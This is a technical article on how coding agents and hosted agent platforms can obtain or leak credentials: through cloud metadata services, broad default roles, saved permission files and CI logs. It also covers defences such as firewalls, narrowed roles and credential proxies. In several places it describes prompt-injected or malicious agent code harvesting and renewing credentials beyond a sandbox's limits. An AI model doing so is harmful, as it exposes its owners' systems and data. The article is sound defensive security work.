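AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* explains that temporary credentials from the metadata service removed the need to write keys into programs or distribute them to machines. This is an improvement over storing a key in a `.env` file because there is no key to commit by accident.

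But the metadata service accepts any request that comes from the machine, without requiring a password or checking which program sent it. If an agent is fixing a failing test on one of the shop's runners, its commands can get the same credentials as the upload program, and so can a malicious package that the agent installs. Environment scrubbing does not prevent this, and a secret scanner that searches the disk beforehand may find nothing, because the credentials don't have to be in any file or variable before a program requests them.

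An agent can also use the role without seeing a credential. AWS's command-line tool automatically requests credentials from the metadata service when it finds none elsewhere, so an agent that decides to upload a build only has to run the upload command.

### What the protections stop

Metadata services could expose credentials to attackers before coding agents existed. Many web applications fetch an address that a user enters, for instance to show a preview of a page. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an attacker could enter the metadata service's address, and the application would fetch and display the role's credentials. Misconfigured firewalls and proxies could also forward an outsider's request to the service.

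The original version of AWS's service, IMDSv1, answers any simple request for a page. Its successor, IMDSv2, requires a program to first obtain a session token with a PUT request, a type that websites and browsers rarely use, and then include the token in later requests. The token only gives access to the metadata service and is separate from the role's credentials. AWS chose PUT because it found that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls do not let such requests through. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* adds that the service rejects PUT requests with a header that proxies commonly add when forwarding requests.

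Google's metadata service requires a special header on every request. An attacker who controls only the URL that an application fetches can't add the header.

These checks work well against someone who controls only part of a request, but an agent with a shell controls all of it and can send a PUT request or add a header as easily as any other program on the machine. Short-lived session tokens don't change this, because the agent can request a new one when the old one expires.

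IMDSv2 is still useful for agents without a shell. If a prompt injection made such an agent open the metadata address with a simple web-fetching tool, IMDSv1 could return the credentials, while IMDSv2 would reject the request. This protection requires the machine to accept only IMDSv2, since a machine that accepts both versions still answers IMDSv1 requests.

AWS also has a hop limit, which can prevent containers from using the service. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* defines it as the number of network hops that the response to the PUT request may make. A container on Docker's default network is one hop further away than the machine. The security researcher Nick Frichette explains that a limit of 1 therefore stops the session token from reaching the container. Programs outside the container can still use the service.

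However, AWS's *IMDSv2* states that machines running Amazon Linux 2023, the company's own operating system, have a default hop limit of 2 so that containers can reach the service. A team that runs an agent in a container on such a machine has to lower the limit itself to block the agent's access. These machines require IMDSv2 by default. On a machine that still accepts IMDSv1, lowering the limit isn't enough, because IMDSv1 needs no session token and so isn't affected.

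A firewall rule that blocks the address from the container is more direct. The agent must not be able to change the rule, so it belongs outside the container. The rule should also cover the service's IPv6 address if that is enabled. If nothing on the machine needs the service, the machine's owner can turn it off, as AWS's *InstanceMetadataOptionsRequest* describes.

| Protection | What it stops | Can an agent's shell command still get credentials? |
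|---|---|---|
| IMDSv2 session token | Forged requests that can only fetch a page | Yes |
| Google's required header | Forged requests that cannot add a header | Yes |
| Hop limit of 1, with IMDSv2 required | Containers on Docker's default network | Not from such a container |
| Firewall rule for the container | All requests from the container | Not from the container |
| Metadata service switched off | All requests | No |

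### Metadata credentials in AgentCore's code interpreter

Companies that use a hosted agent platform have less control over the machine. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents, includes a code interpreter that runs model-written code in a small virtual machine called a microVM. If the customer gives the interpreter a role, a metadata service in the microVM supplies the role's credentials.

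The interpreter has a "sandbox" mode without access to the public internet. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in this mode could still obtain the role's credentials, although AWS filtered the submitted code for such requests. Whoever submitted the code could then use the credentials on another computer, outside the sandbox's network limits. Some of the role's permissions worked only from outside, because code in the sandbox could not reach the relevant AWS services.

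Sonrai Security reported this to AWS, which replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving the interpreter a suitable role. AWS then published a page, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, warning that any code running in the microVM can get the role's credentials in any network mode.

AWS has a point, because code that reads files from a bucket needs a way to log in. But AWS had promised in its documentation that the sandbox provided "complete isolation with no external network access", so a customer could easily have concluded that a role with broad permissions was safe there. The text filter may have added to that impression, although it recognised only certain strings, as a secret scanner does.

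AgentCore now has a setting, described in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, that makes an agent's microVM accept only version 2 metadata requests. Like IMDSv2, it helps against forged requests but not against code that the agent runs.

An employee who can run code in an interpreter can use all of its role's permissions, even without access to the agent's conversation. For example, someone who isn't allowed to open the payroll bucket could read it through an interpreter whose role has access. AWS therefore advises customers never to give the role more privileges than the interpreter's users have.

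### Default roles that covered a whole account or project

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore sets up what an agent needs with a single command and automatically creates a role for it. Unit 42, the research team behind ArtiPACKED, examined that role and found that it was not limited to the agent's own resources.

| What the default role allowed | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Downloading container images from every repository in the account | Read the source code of other agents and of unrelated programs |
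| Reading and changing the stored memory of every agent | Copy users' conversations or plant false information |
| Running code in every code interpreter | Act with the interpreter's role, which may have broader permissions |
| Starting every other agent | Get a more privileged agent to do the work |

An attacker also needed another agent's ID to open its memory. Unit 42 found one in a file inside the other agent's container image, which the role could download. The last two permissions in the table make it hard to judge a role by its own permissions alone, because a team also has to check the roles of every interpreter and agent that the role can start.

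Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025. AWS told the researchers that the roles the toolkit creates automatically "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. The defaults are still broad. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* now gives a similar warning about the policies its newer command-line tool creates, saying they are for development and testing. A narrow default would be safer, since a team that turns a working prototype into a product may well keep the role that came with it.

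The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Unit 42 had found excessive default permissions in Google Cloud too. For *Double Agents*, Unit 42 deployed an agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google Cloud's platform for hosting agents, with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. The credentials belonged to a service agent, an account that Google manages and attaches by default.

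The researchers could use the credentials to list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. An agent that only answered questions about a product manual could therefore have opened a bucket of customer invoices. The credentials also gave access to private Google container images, including ones the researchers had not known about.

The study shows what an attacker would get by taking over an ordinary agent, or by hiding a malicious tool like Unit 42's in an agent that other people deploy. Unit 42 wrote the tool itself, so the study does not demonstrate that an outsider could take over an ordinary agent.

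A second limit kept the researchers out of the company's email. Google checks both a credential's OAuth scopes, which determine the Google services it can be used with, and the permissions of the account it belongs to. The default scopes included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them, but the account had no permission to open anyone's mail or files. If an administrator had later granted the account that permission for one purpose, the scopes would not have prevented it from using the permission for others.

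Google revised its documentation and changed the deployment process that the researchers had used. It also confirmed that the service agent could not alter the production images. It mainly advises customers to replace the default account with their own, which they can limit to what the agent needs. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default account's permissions, so customers who still use it should check what it can read.

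### Eight hours of access from one-hour credentials

The credentials in all these cases were temporary, which limits what somebody can do with a single copy, such as one found in a log. This gives much less protection against code that is still running on the machine and can request new credentials.

Suppose each credential lasts one hour, and an agent's session runs from 9:00 to 17:00. Malicious code requests a credential at 9:00, which works until 10:00. The metadata service has a new one by 9:55, and the code can keep requesting replacements, so it has access for the full eight hours. If it sends a fresh credential to another computer just before 17:00, the attacker can use that copy until almost 18:00.

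The longest possible access is therefore the time the code can request credentials plus the lifetime of one credential. The table applies this to a task that takes only the first 30 minutes of the session.

| Lifetime of each credential | When the code can no longer request one | Longest possible access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | End of the session, after 8 hours | 9 hours |
| 15 minutes | End of the session, after 8 hours | 8 hours 15 minutes |
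| 1 hour | End of the task, after 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | End of the task, after 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

Reducing the lifetime of credentials from an hour to 15 minutes shortens the code's access by only 45 minutes if it can keep requesting new ones. Access ends seven and a half hours sooner if the service stops issuing credentials when the task ends, even if each credential lasts an hour.

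A session can realistically last eight hours, which AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* gives as the default maximum for an AgentCore microVM. AWS stops the microVM sooner if it is inactive for 15 minutes, which helps when an agent has finished. But the agent's own code reports whether it is still doing background work, so malicious code could presumably keep the microVM running until the maximum. If someone sends another request to a stopped session, AWS starts a new microVM for up to another eight hours.

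AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an option, introduced in August 2026, that runs agents on larger machines in the customer's account for up to 14 days. If an agent can renew one-hour credentials throughout such a session, it can have access for up to 337 hours, because credentials issued just before the session ends remain valid for another hour.

### Ending issuance and narrowing the role

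An application that uses AgentCore can stop a session as soon as the task is done. It should then use a new session for the next task, because a request to the old one would start the machine again. A company that uses its own cloud machines can delete the machine after each task or detach its role. Both methods stop new requests for credentials, but a credential that somebody has already copied may work until it expires. The owner can disable it sooner by removing permissions from the role, but this also affects every other session that uses the role.

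While the task is running, the role's permissions determine how much harm the agent can do. AWS gives an example of a role that can only read and write objects in one named bucket. That is much better than access to every bucket, but sessions that share the role can still read or overwrite each other's files. In October 2026, AWS introduced session context keys, which let a single policy restrict each session to its own data. They work only for agents on V2, the newer version of AgentCore's platform.

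It also helps to separate the agent's role from the role the machine needs for maintenance. In AgentCore's option for longer sessions, AWS uses one role to collect the machine's system logs and another for the agent's code. The log-collection role gives the agent's code no permissions. A company that runs its own CI runners should check whether an agent could use any broad permissions the company has given a runner for maintenance.

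If an agent always needs the same few operations, Sonrai Security recommends putting them in a small function outside the agent's environment. The agent can then call the function to save a report, for instance, without needing a role that can write to the bucket. Somebody has to write the function and decide which requests it accepts, so this approach suits predictable work better than open-ended debugging.

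Misuse of a role may not be obvious from logs. Sonrai Security notes that AWS records actions taken with stolen credentials under the code interpreter's identity, so those actions can look like the interpreter's normal work. AWS also doesn't log who runs code in an interpreter by default. Turning on this logging makes it easier to find out who ran the code, but doesn't stop anyone from using the credentials.

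The shop's agent doesn't need the upload role to fix a failing test. The shop could run the agent on a machine with no role attached, then upload the reviewed build from a different runner. The agent could still send requests to the metadata service, but the service would have no role credentials to return.

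## Logs, transcripts and saved approvals: secrets that agents write down

A coding agent on a machine with no role attached gets no credentials from the metadata service, but its task may still require a database password or an API token. Once the secret appears in a command or its output, the agent's records can keep a copy long after the task ends.

### One command, several records

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code how many orders in a shop's staging database have no delivery address. Claude finds the database password in a configuration file and proposes a command that starts with `PGPASSWORD=tulip-harbour` (a dummy value), followed by the name of the database program. The developer approves the command and tells Claude Code not to ask about it again.

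The password is now in the context window twice, because Claude read it in the configuration file and then wrote it in the command. Claude Code saves both copies in the session transcript. It also saves the approved command as a permission rule in the project folder. If the developer asks for a handoff note, which tells a colleague or a later session how to continue the work, Claude may copy the command into the note too.

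| Record | What writes it | Where it usually ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Command output | The program that the agent runs | The context window, then the transcript |
| Session transcript | The harness | A plaintext file in the home directory |
| Memory or handoff note | The agent | Often the project folder |
| Saved permission rule | The harness, after the user approves a command | The project folder, in Claude Code's case |
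| CI log | The CI service | The code host, where outsiders can read the logs of public projects |

Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but saved approval rules don't expire, and a committed note stays in the repository's history. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found secrets that developers had committed to GitHub in chat transcripts, agent memory files, and handoff and deployment notes. Apiiro also found secrets in the settings that let GitHub's Copilot run certain commands in VS Code without approval.

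### Skills that print credentials for debugging

Programmers often make a script print a value to check that it has loaded. If they run the script in a terminal, usually only they see the value, but if an agent runs the script, the value enters the agent's context window.

In their 2026 study *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and colleagues measured how often agent skills leak credentials. They sampled 17,022 of the roughly 170,000 skills on SkillsMP, an online directory, and examined the sample with automated code analysis, sandboxed test runs and manual inspection. They found problems in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample. Debug logging, mainly ordinary print statements, made up 73.5% of the vulnerabilities.

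The share is probably so large because the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. A skill's author can test the script by hand, see the token on their own screen, and find nothing wrong with that. A secret scanner won't find the token in the script, because the script contains only the variable's name. The author can avoid the leak by printing only whether the token has loaded.

### What "don't ask again" saves

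Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. To avoid repeated prompts, a user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic says that when a user first chooses this option, Claude Code creates `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file in the project folder.

A saved rule can be a pattern or an exact command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a file with both. One rule allows any command that starts with `npm test`, and it contains no secret. The other is a complete request for a project's closed issues, including the access token in its header. Claude Code needs the full text of the second command to recognise it next time, so it saves the token too.

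An exact rule also saves the user little trouble, because it covers only that one command. If Claude later runs a slightly different query on the staging database, the developer may get another prompt, and approving it can save another rule with the same password. Files therefore tend to collect secrets as people work. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten files larger than 8 KB, but in fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes.

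Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's current models. A more capable model would not prevent it, because the harness writes the file. According to Cornelißen, Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full command in such a file by default.

### Why the ignore rule did not keep the file off GitHub

The local settings file is for one person on one computer, and Claude Code tries to keep it out of git. When it first writes the file in a git repository, it adds the filename to the user's global excludes, a list of files that git ignores in all of that user's repositories on that machine. Menow's *Claude Code* points out that the tool does not add the name to the project's own `.gitignore`, which goes to everyone who clones the repository.

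This leaves several gaps. If a developer starts a project in an ordinary folder and turns it into a repository a week later, Claude Code may already have written the file without adding the rule. If the developer copies the folder to a new laptop, the copy includes the file but not the global ignore list. And if somebody has already committed the file, an ignore rule has no effect, because git keeps recording changes to files it already tracks.

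In any of these cases, a routine request to commit all changes can add the settings file to the commit. Apiiro found a current copy of the file containing a secret in 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of them, a commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author. This suggests that neither Claude nor the user noticed the secret before committing it, though it doesn't show who decided to include the file.

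### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories between 1 and 3 November 2026 and published its results a few days later. It found 104,185 copies of the local settings file in 103,617 repositories. Of the copies, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 different secrets.

iTnews lists 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for the database platform Supabase, so more than a third of the secrets opened a database directly. There were also 43 SSH logins for public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab or npm, and 23 AWS keys. Most files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One file contained the owner password for the database of a medical-records app.

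Apiiro then widened the search to older versions of the file, to saved chat transcripts, and to the shared settings file that teams commit on purpose. That raised the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Some had been deleted from the current version of a project, but anyone could still find them in its history.

Apiiro judged the values by their format and context, as Menow explains, and did not try to log in with any of them. That was reasonable, because logging in to a stranger's database to check a password could be unlawful. But it means that 2,539 is a count of likely secrets, and the totals may include expired tokens and passwords for test databases. One organisation that Apiiro contacted confirmed that its key had been working.

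GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, published a second count on 9 November. The count covered everything people had pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including material since removed. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 repositories, and that 5,343 of them (about 17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The others may have expired, or GitGuardian may have had no way to test them.

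GitGuardian's total is much larger than Apiiro's, even though Apiiro also searched older versions. Part of the difference probably comes from repositories that their owners have since deleted or made private. Those owners may have acted too late, since anyone monitoring GitHub while the repository was public could have copied the credential.

### Copies in npm packages and container images

The same file can also leave a developer's machine without going through git. In April 2026, Lakera, an AI security company owned by Check Point, studied copies of it in published npm packages. Its researchers were following up a LinkedIn post by Kirill Efimov, who had first noticed the copies.

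Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the local settings file in 428 of them. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of these files (about one in 13), in 30 packages, contained live credentials. The credentials included npm logins, GitHub personal access tokens and API keys for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to 田渕 (2026), in *Claude Codeに情報流出の脆弱性 知らぬ間に認証情報を配布する開発者たち*. Publishing an npm login inside an npm package is especially risky because a thief may be able to use the login to release a malicious version of that package.

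npm does not leave out the `.claude` folder by default. It can follow a project's `.gitignore`, but it does not read the user's global git list, which is where Claude Code puts its rule. A line in the project's `.gitignore` would therefore often have protected the package as well. It stops doing so if the project has an `.npmignore` file, because npm then follows that file instead. Lakera recommends excluding the folder in both, and checking the list of files that npm would publish before each release.

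Container images have the same problem. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, a site where developers share images. One token for the web services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of the same image. Deleting the settings file from the project would not remove the token from those versions.

| Count | What it covers | Secrets found | Did anyone test them? |
|---|---|---|---|
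| Apiiro, current files | Local settings files on public GitHub in early November 2026 | 1,379 in 1,122 files | No |
| Apiiro, wider search | Also older versions, shared settings and chat transcripts | 2,539 in 1,994 repositories | No |
| GitGuardian | Everything pushed to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 in 23,276 repositories | Yes, and 5,343 worked |
| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages | 33 files with credentials in 30 packages | TechTalks calls them live |

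Lakera's rate of one file in 13 is about seven times Apiiro's 1.1%. Package authors may use Claude Code more heavily and so have longer files, and the two companies may have counted different things as credentials, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that package authors are more careless. Lakera's rate also rests on only 33 files.

### Anthropic's reply, and a fall that nobody has explained

Users had been reporting the problem to Anthropic on GitHub since August 2025. Apiiro also shared its research with the company before publication. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not removed secrets because many good tools for this already existed. He added, "we are looking into what we can do to prevent this".

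According to iTnews, Cherny's team planned to prototype basic secret scanning inside Claude Code. It also planned to prototype a way to catch commands that contain secrets in auto mode, where a classifier checks commands in place of the user. Cherny recommended auto mode over permission rules, but agreed when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen there. The coverage up to 10 November mentions no released fix. GitLab's guide still describes the ignore rule as one that Claude Code adds only to the developer's own machine.

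Cherny argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them, since Claude Code adds the ignore rule when it creates the file. GitGuardian disputes this because it reviewed about 3,000 cases and found every secret in a permission rule in the exact form that the permission prompt writes. People are very unlikely to have typed so many such rules by hand. The gaps in the ignore rule explain the exposed files better, because they let files created by Claude Code be committed.

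GitGuardian also found that monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, a drop of 92%. GitGuardian says it doesn't know why and that Anthropic would have to explain. Apiiro's report came out after the drop, so it can't be the cause. Lakera's study appeared on 22 April and may have made some developers more careful. Apiiro could still reproduce the underlying behaviour in November.

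### Why scanners missed the passwords

Cherny also recommended the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts provide. In Apiiro's results, two popular scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, flagged 564 (50%) and 643 (57%) of the 1,122 files. Both missed the same 215 files.

Together, the two scanners flagged 907 files, about 81%. They overlapped on only 300 of these, which is a good reason to use more than one. They still missed about one file in five, which matters more for a team whose agents write a new record in every session. A flagged file may also contain several secrets, and the counts don't show whether the scanners found them all.

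Scanners mostly recognise credentials by their format. Many services start their tokens with fixed letters, which makes them easy to find, and a long random string is suspicious even without such a prefix. A password that a person made up may have no fixed prefix and not look random, so a scanner can miss it.

| Part of a saved command, with dummy values | What a scanner has to go on |
|---|---|
| `PRIVATE-TOKEN: glpat-DUMMY` | The letters that GitLab puts at the start of its tokens |
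| `PGPASSWORD=tulip-harbour` | A variable name followed by ordinary words |
| `sshpass -p tulip-harbour` | An option of a program that supplies SSH passwords |
| `mysql -ptulip-harbour` | An option with the password attached to it |

Apiiro describes such a password as "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". A scanner that flagged everything after `-p` would raise mostly false alarms, because in many other commands that option introduces a port number or a folder name. To be more accurate, the scanner would need rules for what each option means in each program. It would also have to search settings files full of approved commands, which are a fairly new place to look.

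Attackers use these scanners too. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm packages, ran TruffleHog on its victims' files, and presumably missed some of the same passwords. But an attacker who knows about Claude Code's settings file can open it and read the commands, so looking ordinary does little to protect a password there.

### Removing saved secrets and preventing new ones

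An owner who finds a secret in the file should replace the secret before cleaning anything up, and Apiiro recommends replacing every credential the file has ever contained. Copies can remain in the git history, in other people's forks and clones, and on the developer's own machine. Anthropic writes that Claude Code automatically backs up its configuration files and keeps the five most recent versions, so a deleted rule may still be in a backup.

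The simplest way to prevent new leaks is to add the file to each project's `.gitignore`. A code host can also reject any push that adds a file with this name, and GitLab explains how to set up such a push rule. For this leak, a filename rule is more reliable than a scanner because it works no matter what the password looks like. It doesn't help with transcripts or handoff notes, which can have any name.

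The push rule has two limits that an administrator could easily miss. It checks only files that a push adds, so it lets through changes to files that git already tracks. GitLab also applies a rule set for a group of projects only to projects created afterwards, so each existing project needs its own rule. GitLab offers push rules and a scanner for the contents of each push only on its paid plans.

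Keeping the secret out of the command is better still. If the staging password is in an environment variable, Claude can write the variable's name, and the shell fills in the value only when it runs the command. The transcript and the saved rule then contain just the name. The agent can still read the variable, so this prevents accidental copies but not deliberate theft. It also doesn't help if the database program prints its full address, including the password, in an error message.

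Users can also write permission rules by hand. A pattern such as `Bash(npm run test *)`, one of Anthropic's examples, contains no secret and covers more than one command. For a database, a broad pattern could be worse than the leak it prevents, because a rule that allows any `psql` command would let the agent delete tables without asking. A login that can only read the staging database would make such a rule much safer.

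### How CI log masking works

Nobody approves commands on a CI runner, so no rule of this kind builds up, but the job's log records what the commands print. CI services redact secrets from these logs by masking. Unlike a secret scanner, the service already has the secrets that a project's owner has stored in its settings, so it can search the log for those exact values.

In GitHub Actions, the runner masks secrets in the log while the job is running. If the shop's owner stores `tulip-harbour` as a secret and a test prints it, the runner writes three asterisks to the log instead. The runner doesn't need to recognise the password's format, so it can mask one that gitleaks and TruffleHog would probably both miss.

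Masking also fails when the printed text differs from the stored value. GitHub's runner masks some common variations, such as a single round of base64 encoding, but GitHub says in its documentation that it can't guarantee masking for every way of transforming a secret.

| What the job prints | Does GitHub's runner mask it? |
|---|---|
| The stored password | Yes |
| The password in base64 | Usually |
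| The password encoded in base64 twice | No |
| One field of a secret stored as a block of JSON | Not reliably |
| A new token that the job obtained with the password | Only if the workflow registers it first |
| A password from a `.env` file in the repository | Only if the workflow registers it first |

GitHub advises owners to store each password as a separate secret rather than storing several together in structured data such as JSON. If a block contains five passwords and a program prints one, the printed text doesn't match the stored block, so GitHub may not redact it from the log.

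The last two rows are particularly relevant to agents. An agent debugging a deployment might request temporary cloud credentials and print them to check that the request worked. The runner doesn't mask these new values unless the workflow is set up to register them for masking. An agent can also find a password in the repository that nobody stored in GitHub's settings.

Masking applies to the log, not to the command output that the harness passes to the model. A maintainer may therefore see asterisks in the log even though the model provider has received the password. If the workflow saves the agent's transcript as an artifact, the password can appear there unmasked too.

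### The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

An attack from before most teams ran agents in CI shows what can happen when a log contains secrets in a form the runner does not recognise. More than 23,000 repositories used `tj-actions/changed-files`, a GitHub Actions add-on that lists the files a pull request has changed. In March 2025, an attacker gained write access to the add-on's repository and pointed its version tags, which workflows use to choose a release, at malicious code.

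Workflows that referenced one of these versions then ran the attacker's code, even though their own files had not changed. The code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them to the job's log, encoded twice in base64. The runner redacted only the original values and known variations of them, so the encoded secrets stayed in the log. In a public repository, outsiders could open the log and decode them within seconds.

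The malicious code wrote the secrets to the log, which every job has to send to GitHub, so it did not need to send them to a server of its own. But it first had to download the script that searched the memory, and a firewall that allowed only approved addresses could have stopped the attack at that point. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection could also leak secrets through the log, perhaps without downloading anything. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code's GitHub Action, a small alteration got an API key past GitHub's secret scanner.

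The damage was small relative to the number of users. The security company Endor Labs counted 218 repositories that had exposed secrets in their logs. Most of these secrets were GitHub's temporary job tokens, which expire when the job ends, so an outsider who opened the log an hour later usually couldn't have used them. Some projects also exposed credentials for npm, Docker Hub or AWS, which could remain valid until their owners replaced them.

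Workflows that named a commit from before the attack kept running the old code, because an attacker can move a version tag but can't change what a commit contains. Owners of affected projects had to delete the logs and replace every long-lived credential that the jobs had used. This was less urgent for private repositories, but everyone with read access could open those logs too, including any agent that a developer had asked to investigate a failed build.

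## Credential proxies: keeping the real value outside the workspace

A credential proxy keeps the real value of a secret outside the workspace, so the agent's commands cannot print it, whereas log masking has to recognise a secret after a command has printed it. Claude Code's git proxy keeps GitHub credentials outside the workspace, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Docker now offer proxies that work with many other web services.

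### One request through a proxy

Suppose an agent needs to read a bug report in the shop's private GitHub repository. The agent's workspace has an environment variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but its value is a meaningless placeholder such as `PLACEHOLDER_1`. Docker's *Architecture* describes most of the following steps for Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines.

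1. The agent runs a command that puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header, where GitHub expects a token.
2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches the proxy, which runs outside it.
3. The proxy checks whether the workspace may contact `api.github.com`. A stricter proxy also checks the method (the kind of operation) and the path (the part of the address after the host name). It might allow GET requests, which read issues, and reject DELETE requests.
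4. The proxy looks up the real token and puts it in the header in place of the placeholder.
5. It forwards the request to GitHub and can record the session, time, method and address.
6. GitHub returns the bug report, and the proxy passes it on to the agent.

If the agent prints the variable, only the placeholder enters the context window. A copy in a transcript or a saved approval is harmless because GitHub would reject it. But any program in the workspace can send the placeholder through the proxy, so a malicious dependency can use the real token for as long as the proxy accepts its requests, even though it can't copy the token out.

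A proxy can also add the credential to a request that has none. The placeholder mainly helps with programs that won't start without a token.

### Why encryption complicates this

Most web services require HTTPS, which encrypts requests between the sending program and the service. An ordinary proxy forwards the encrypted data and can read little more than the host name. Anthropic explains that such a proxy can't add a credential because it can't read the request.

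A proxy that only filters traffic is not a credential proxy, because commands still need their own credentials. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a built-in proxy of this kind, which limits where commands can connect by checking host names without decrypting traffic. With Claude Code's masking setting, Anthropic's proxy also replaces the masked value with the real one.

One way to avoid decrypting the agent's traffic is to run a custom tool outside the workspace. To read issue 12, the agent calls the tool, which sends the encrypted request to GitHub with the real token. Someone has to build the tool, though, and decide which operations it offers.

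Claude Code can similarly use a proxy for its own model requests. The `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting makes it send them to the proxy in readable form, and the proxy adds the API key. With this setup, Claude Code's environment would not have contained the key that Microsoft's researchers extracted.

The other way, which Docker's proxy uses, is to decrypt the traffic. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a program accepts if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it. The operator creates a private certificate authority for the proxy and adds it to the workspace's trusted list. When a command connects to `api.github.com`, the proxy presents a certificate for that name signed by the private authority. The command accepts the certificate and sends the proxy an encrypted request. The proxy decrypts the request, inserts the token and forwards it to GitHub over a second encrypted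 connection.

A decrypting proxy works with many existing programs, but they look for trusted certificates in different places, so the sandboxing tool devsandbox sets separate variables for Node.js, Python's requests library, curl and git, and another for programs in general. Some programs accept only a particular certificate (certificate pinning) and fail behind the proxy. The proxy can also read everything that passes through it, including private code, so its operator must be trustworthy.

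### Where the real value exists

Current products differ in whether the real value enters the workspace, and for how long.

| Where the real value exists | Example | What code in the workspace can read |
|---|---|---|
| In the workspace for the whole session | An ordinary environment variable in an OpenAI-hosted sandbox | The real value, at any time |
| In one command's process | An AWS Secrets Manager reference | The reference, and possibly the real value while the command runs |
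| Only outside the workspace | OpenAI and Anthropic vault credentials, Docker's stored secrets | A placeholder |
| Only outside, behind a tool | A login for a remote MCP server in OpenAI's vault | The tool's results |

Many teams keep secrets in a secrets manager, which stores them encrypted, and load them into environment variables when a program starts. This practice belongs in the first row. OpenAI warns that "injecting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to agent-generated code". Ordinary environment variables in Codex cloud are also exposed this way, but its setup secrets are not.

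### Vaults at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic host agents for developers who build their own applications, and both offer vaults for credentials. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced environment variables in vaults as a public beta.

With OpenAI's feature, the developer stores a token with a variable name and a list of hosts that may receive the token. A separate list controls which hosts the sandbox can contact. The shop's agent could therefore download packages from npm and read issues on GitHub, while the proxy would supply the GitHub token only to GitHub. The feature works only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts.

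Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets a developer limit a vault credential to certain URL paths. OpenAI accepts exact host names, and Anthropic's *Credentials* also allows wildcards such as `*.example.com`. If a GitHub token gives access to 40 repositories, an agent allowed to send it to `api.github.com` can use it for all 40.

Anthropic also has an "unrestricted" option, which supplies the secret to any host that the session's network rules permit. On an open network, this removes most of the protection, because an attacker's server that was sent the placeholder would receive the real secret. Anthropic strongly recommends listing the hosts that may receive the secret.

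The risk of exposure also depends on which parts of a request the proxy changes. Suppose an agent reports a bug on GitHub and includes its environment variables, which contain only the placeholder. If the proxy replaces placeholders in the request body as well as in the headers, the published issue will contain the real token, even if the proxy's list of hosts is correct.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a setting that limits placeholder replacement to the headers, which is enough for most services. By default, the proxy also replaces placeholders outside the headers, so this setting is worth changing. In August 2026, Docker still described replacing placeholders for custom secrets anywhere in a request. It now replaces them only in chosen headers, which seems the better default.

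Replacing a placeholder also doesn't work if a program has to calculate something from the secret. AWS's tools, for example, use a secret key to sign each request. In the sandbox they would sign with the placeholder, and AWS would reject the requests. OpenAI recommends keeping such a credential in the developer's application. The agent then requests the operation through a function tool, and the application runs it.

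When a developer replaces a credential in OpenAI's vault, an existing sandbox keeps the old one, so the developer has to start a new session to use the replacement. Deleting a credential from the vault doesn't stop a running session or revoke the token at GitHub, so the developer has to do both after a suspected misuse. Anthropic periodically looks up the credentials in its vault again, so a replacement or deletion reaches running sessions without a restart.

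### Docker's credentials on the host

Docker Sandboxes keeps credentials on the developer's computer, usually in the operating system's keychain. For common services such as GitHub, the proxy comes configured with the hosts and headers to use. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy inserts these credentials only into HTTPS requests.

The user can store a token or a command that supplies one. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* uses `gh auth token`, which prints the token from the GitHub login already on the computer. Docker runs the command outside the virtual machine and caches the result for 55 minutes by default. After that, it runs the command again the next time the proxy needs the token.

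The agent can use a GitHub login for as long as it lasts, even if that is months, because the proxy fetches the token again each time the 55-minute cache expires. The cache can delay the switch to a new login. If the proxy fetched the old token at 9:00 and the user replaces it at 9:05, the proxy may keep sending the old one until 9:55. A setting avoids this delay by making Docker run the command for every use.

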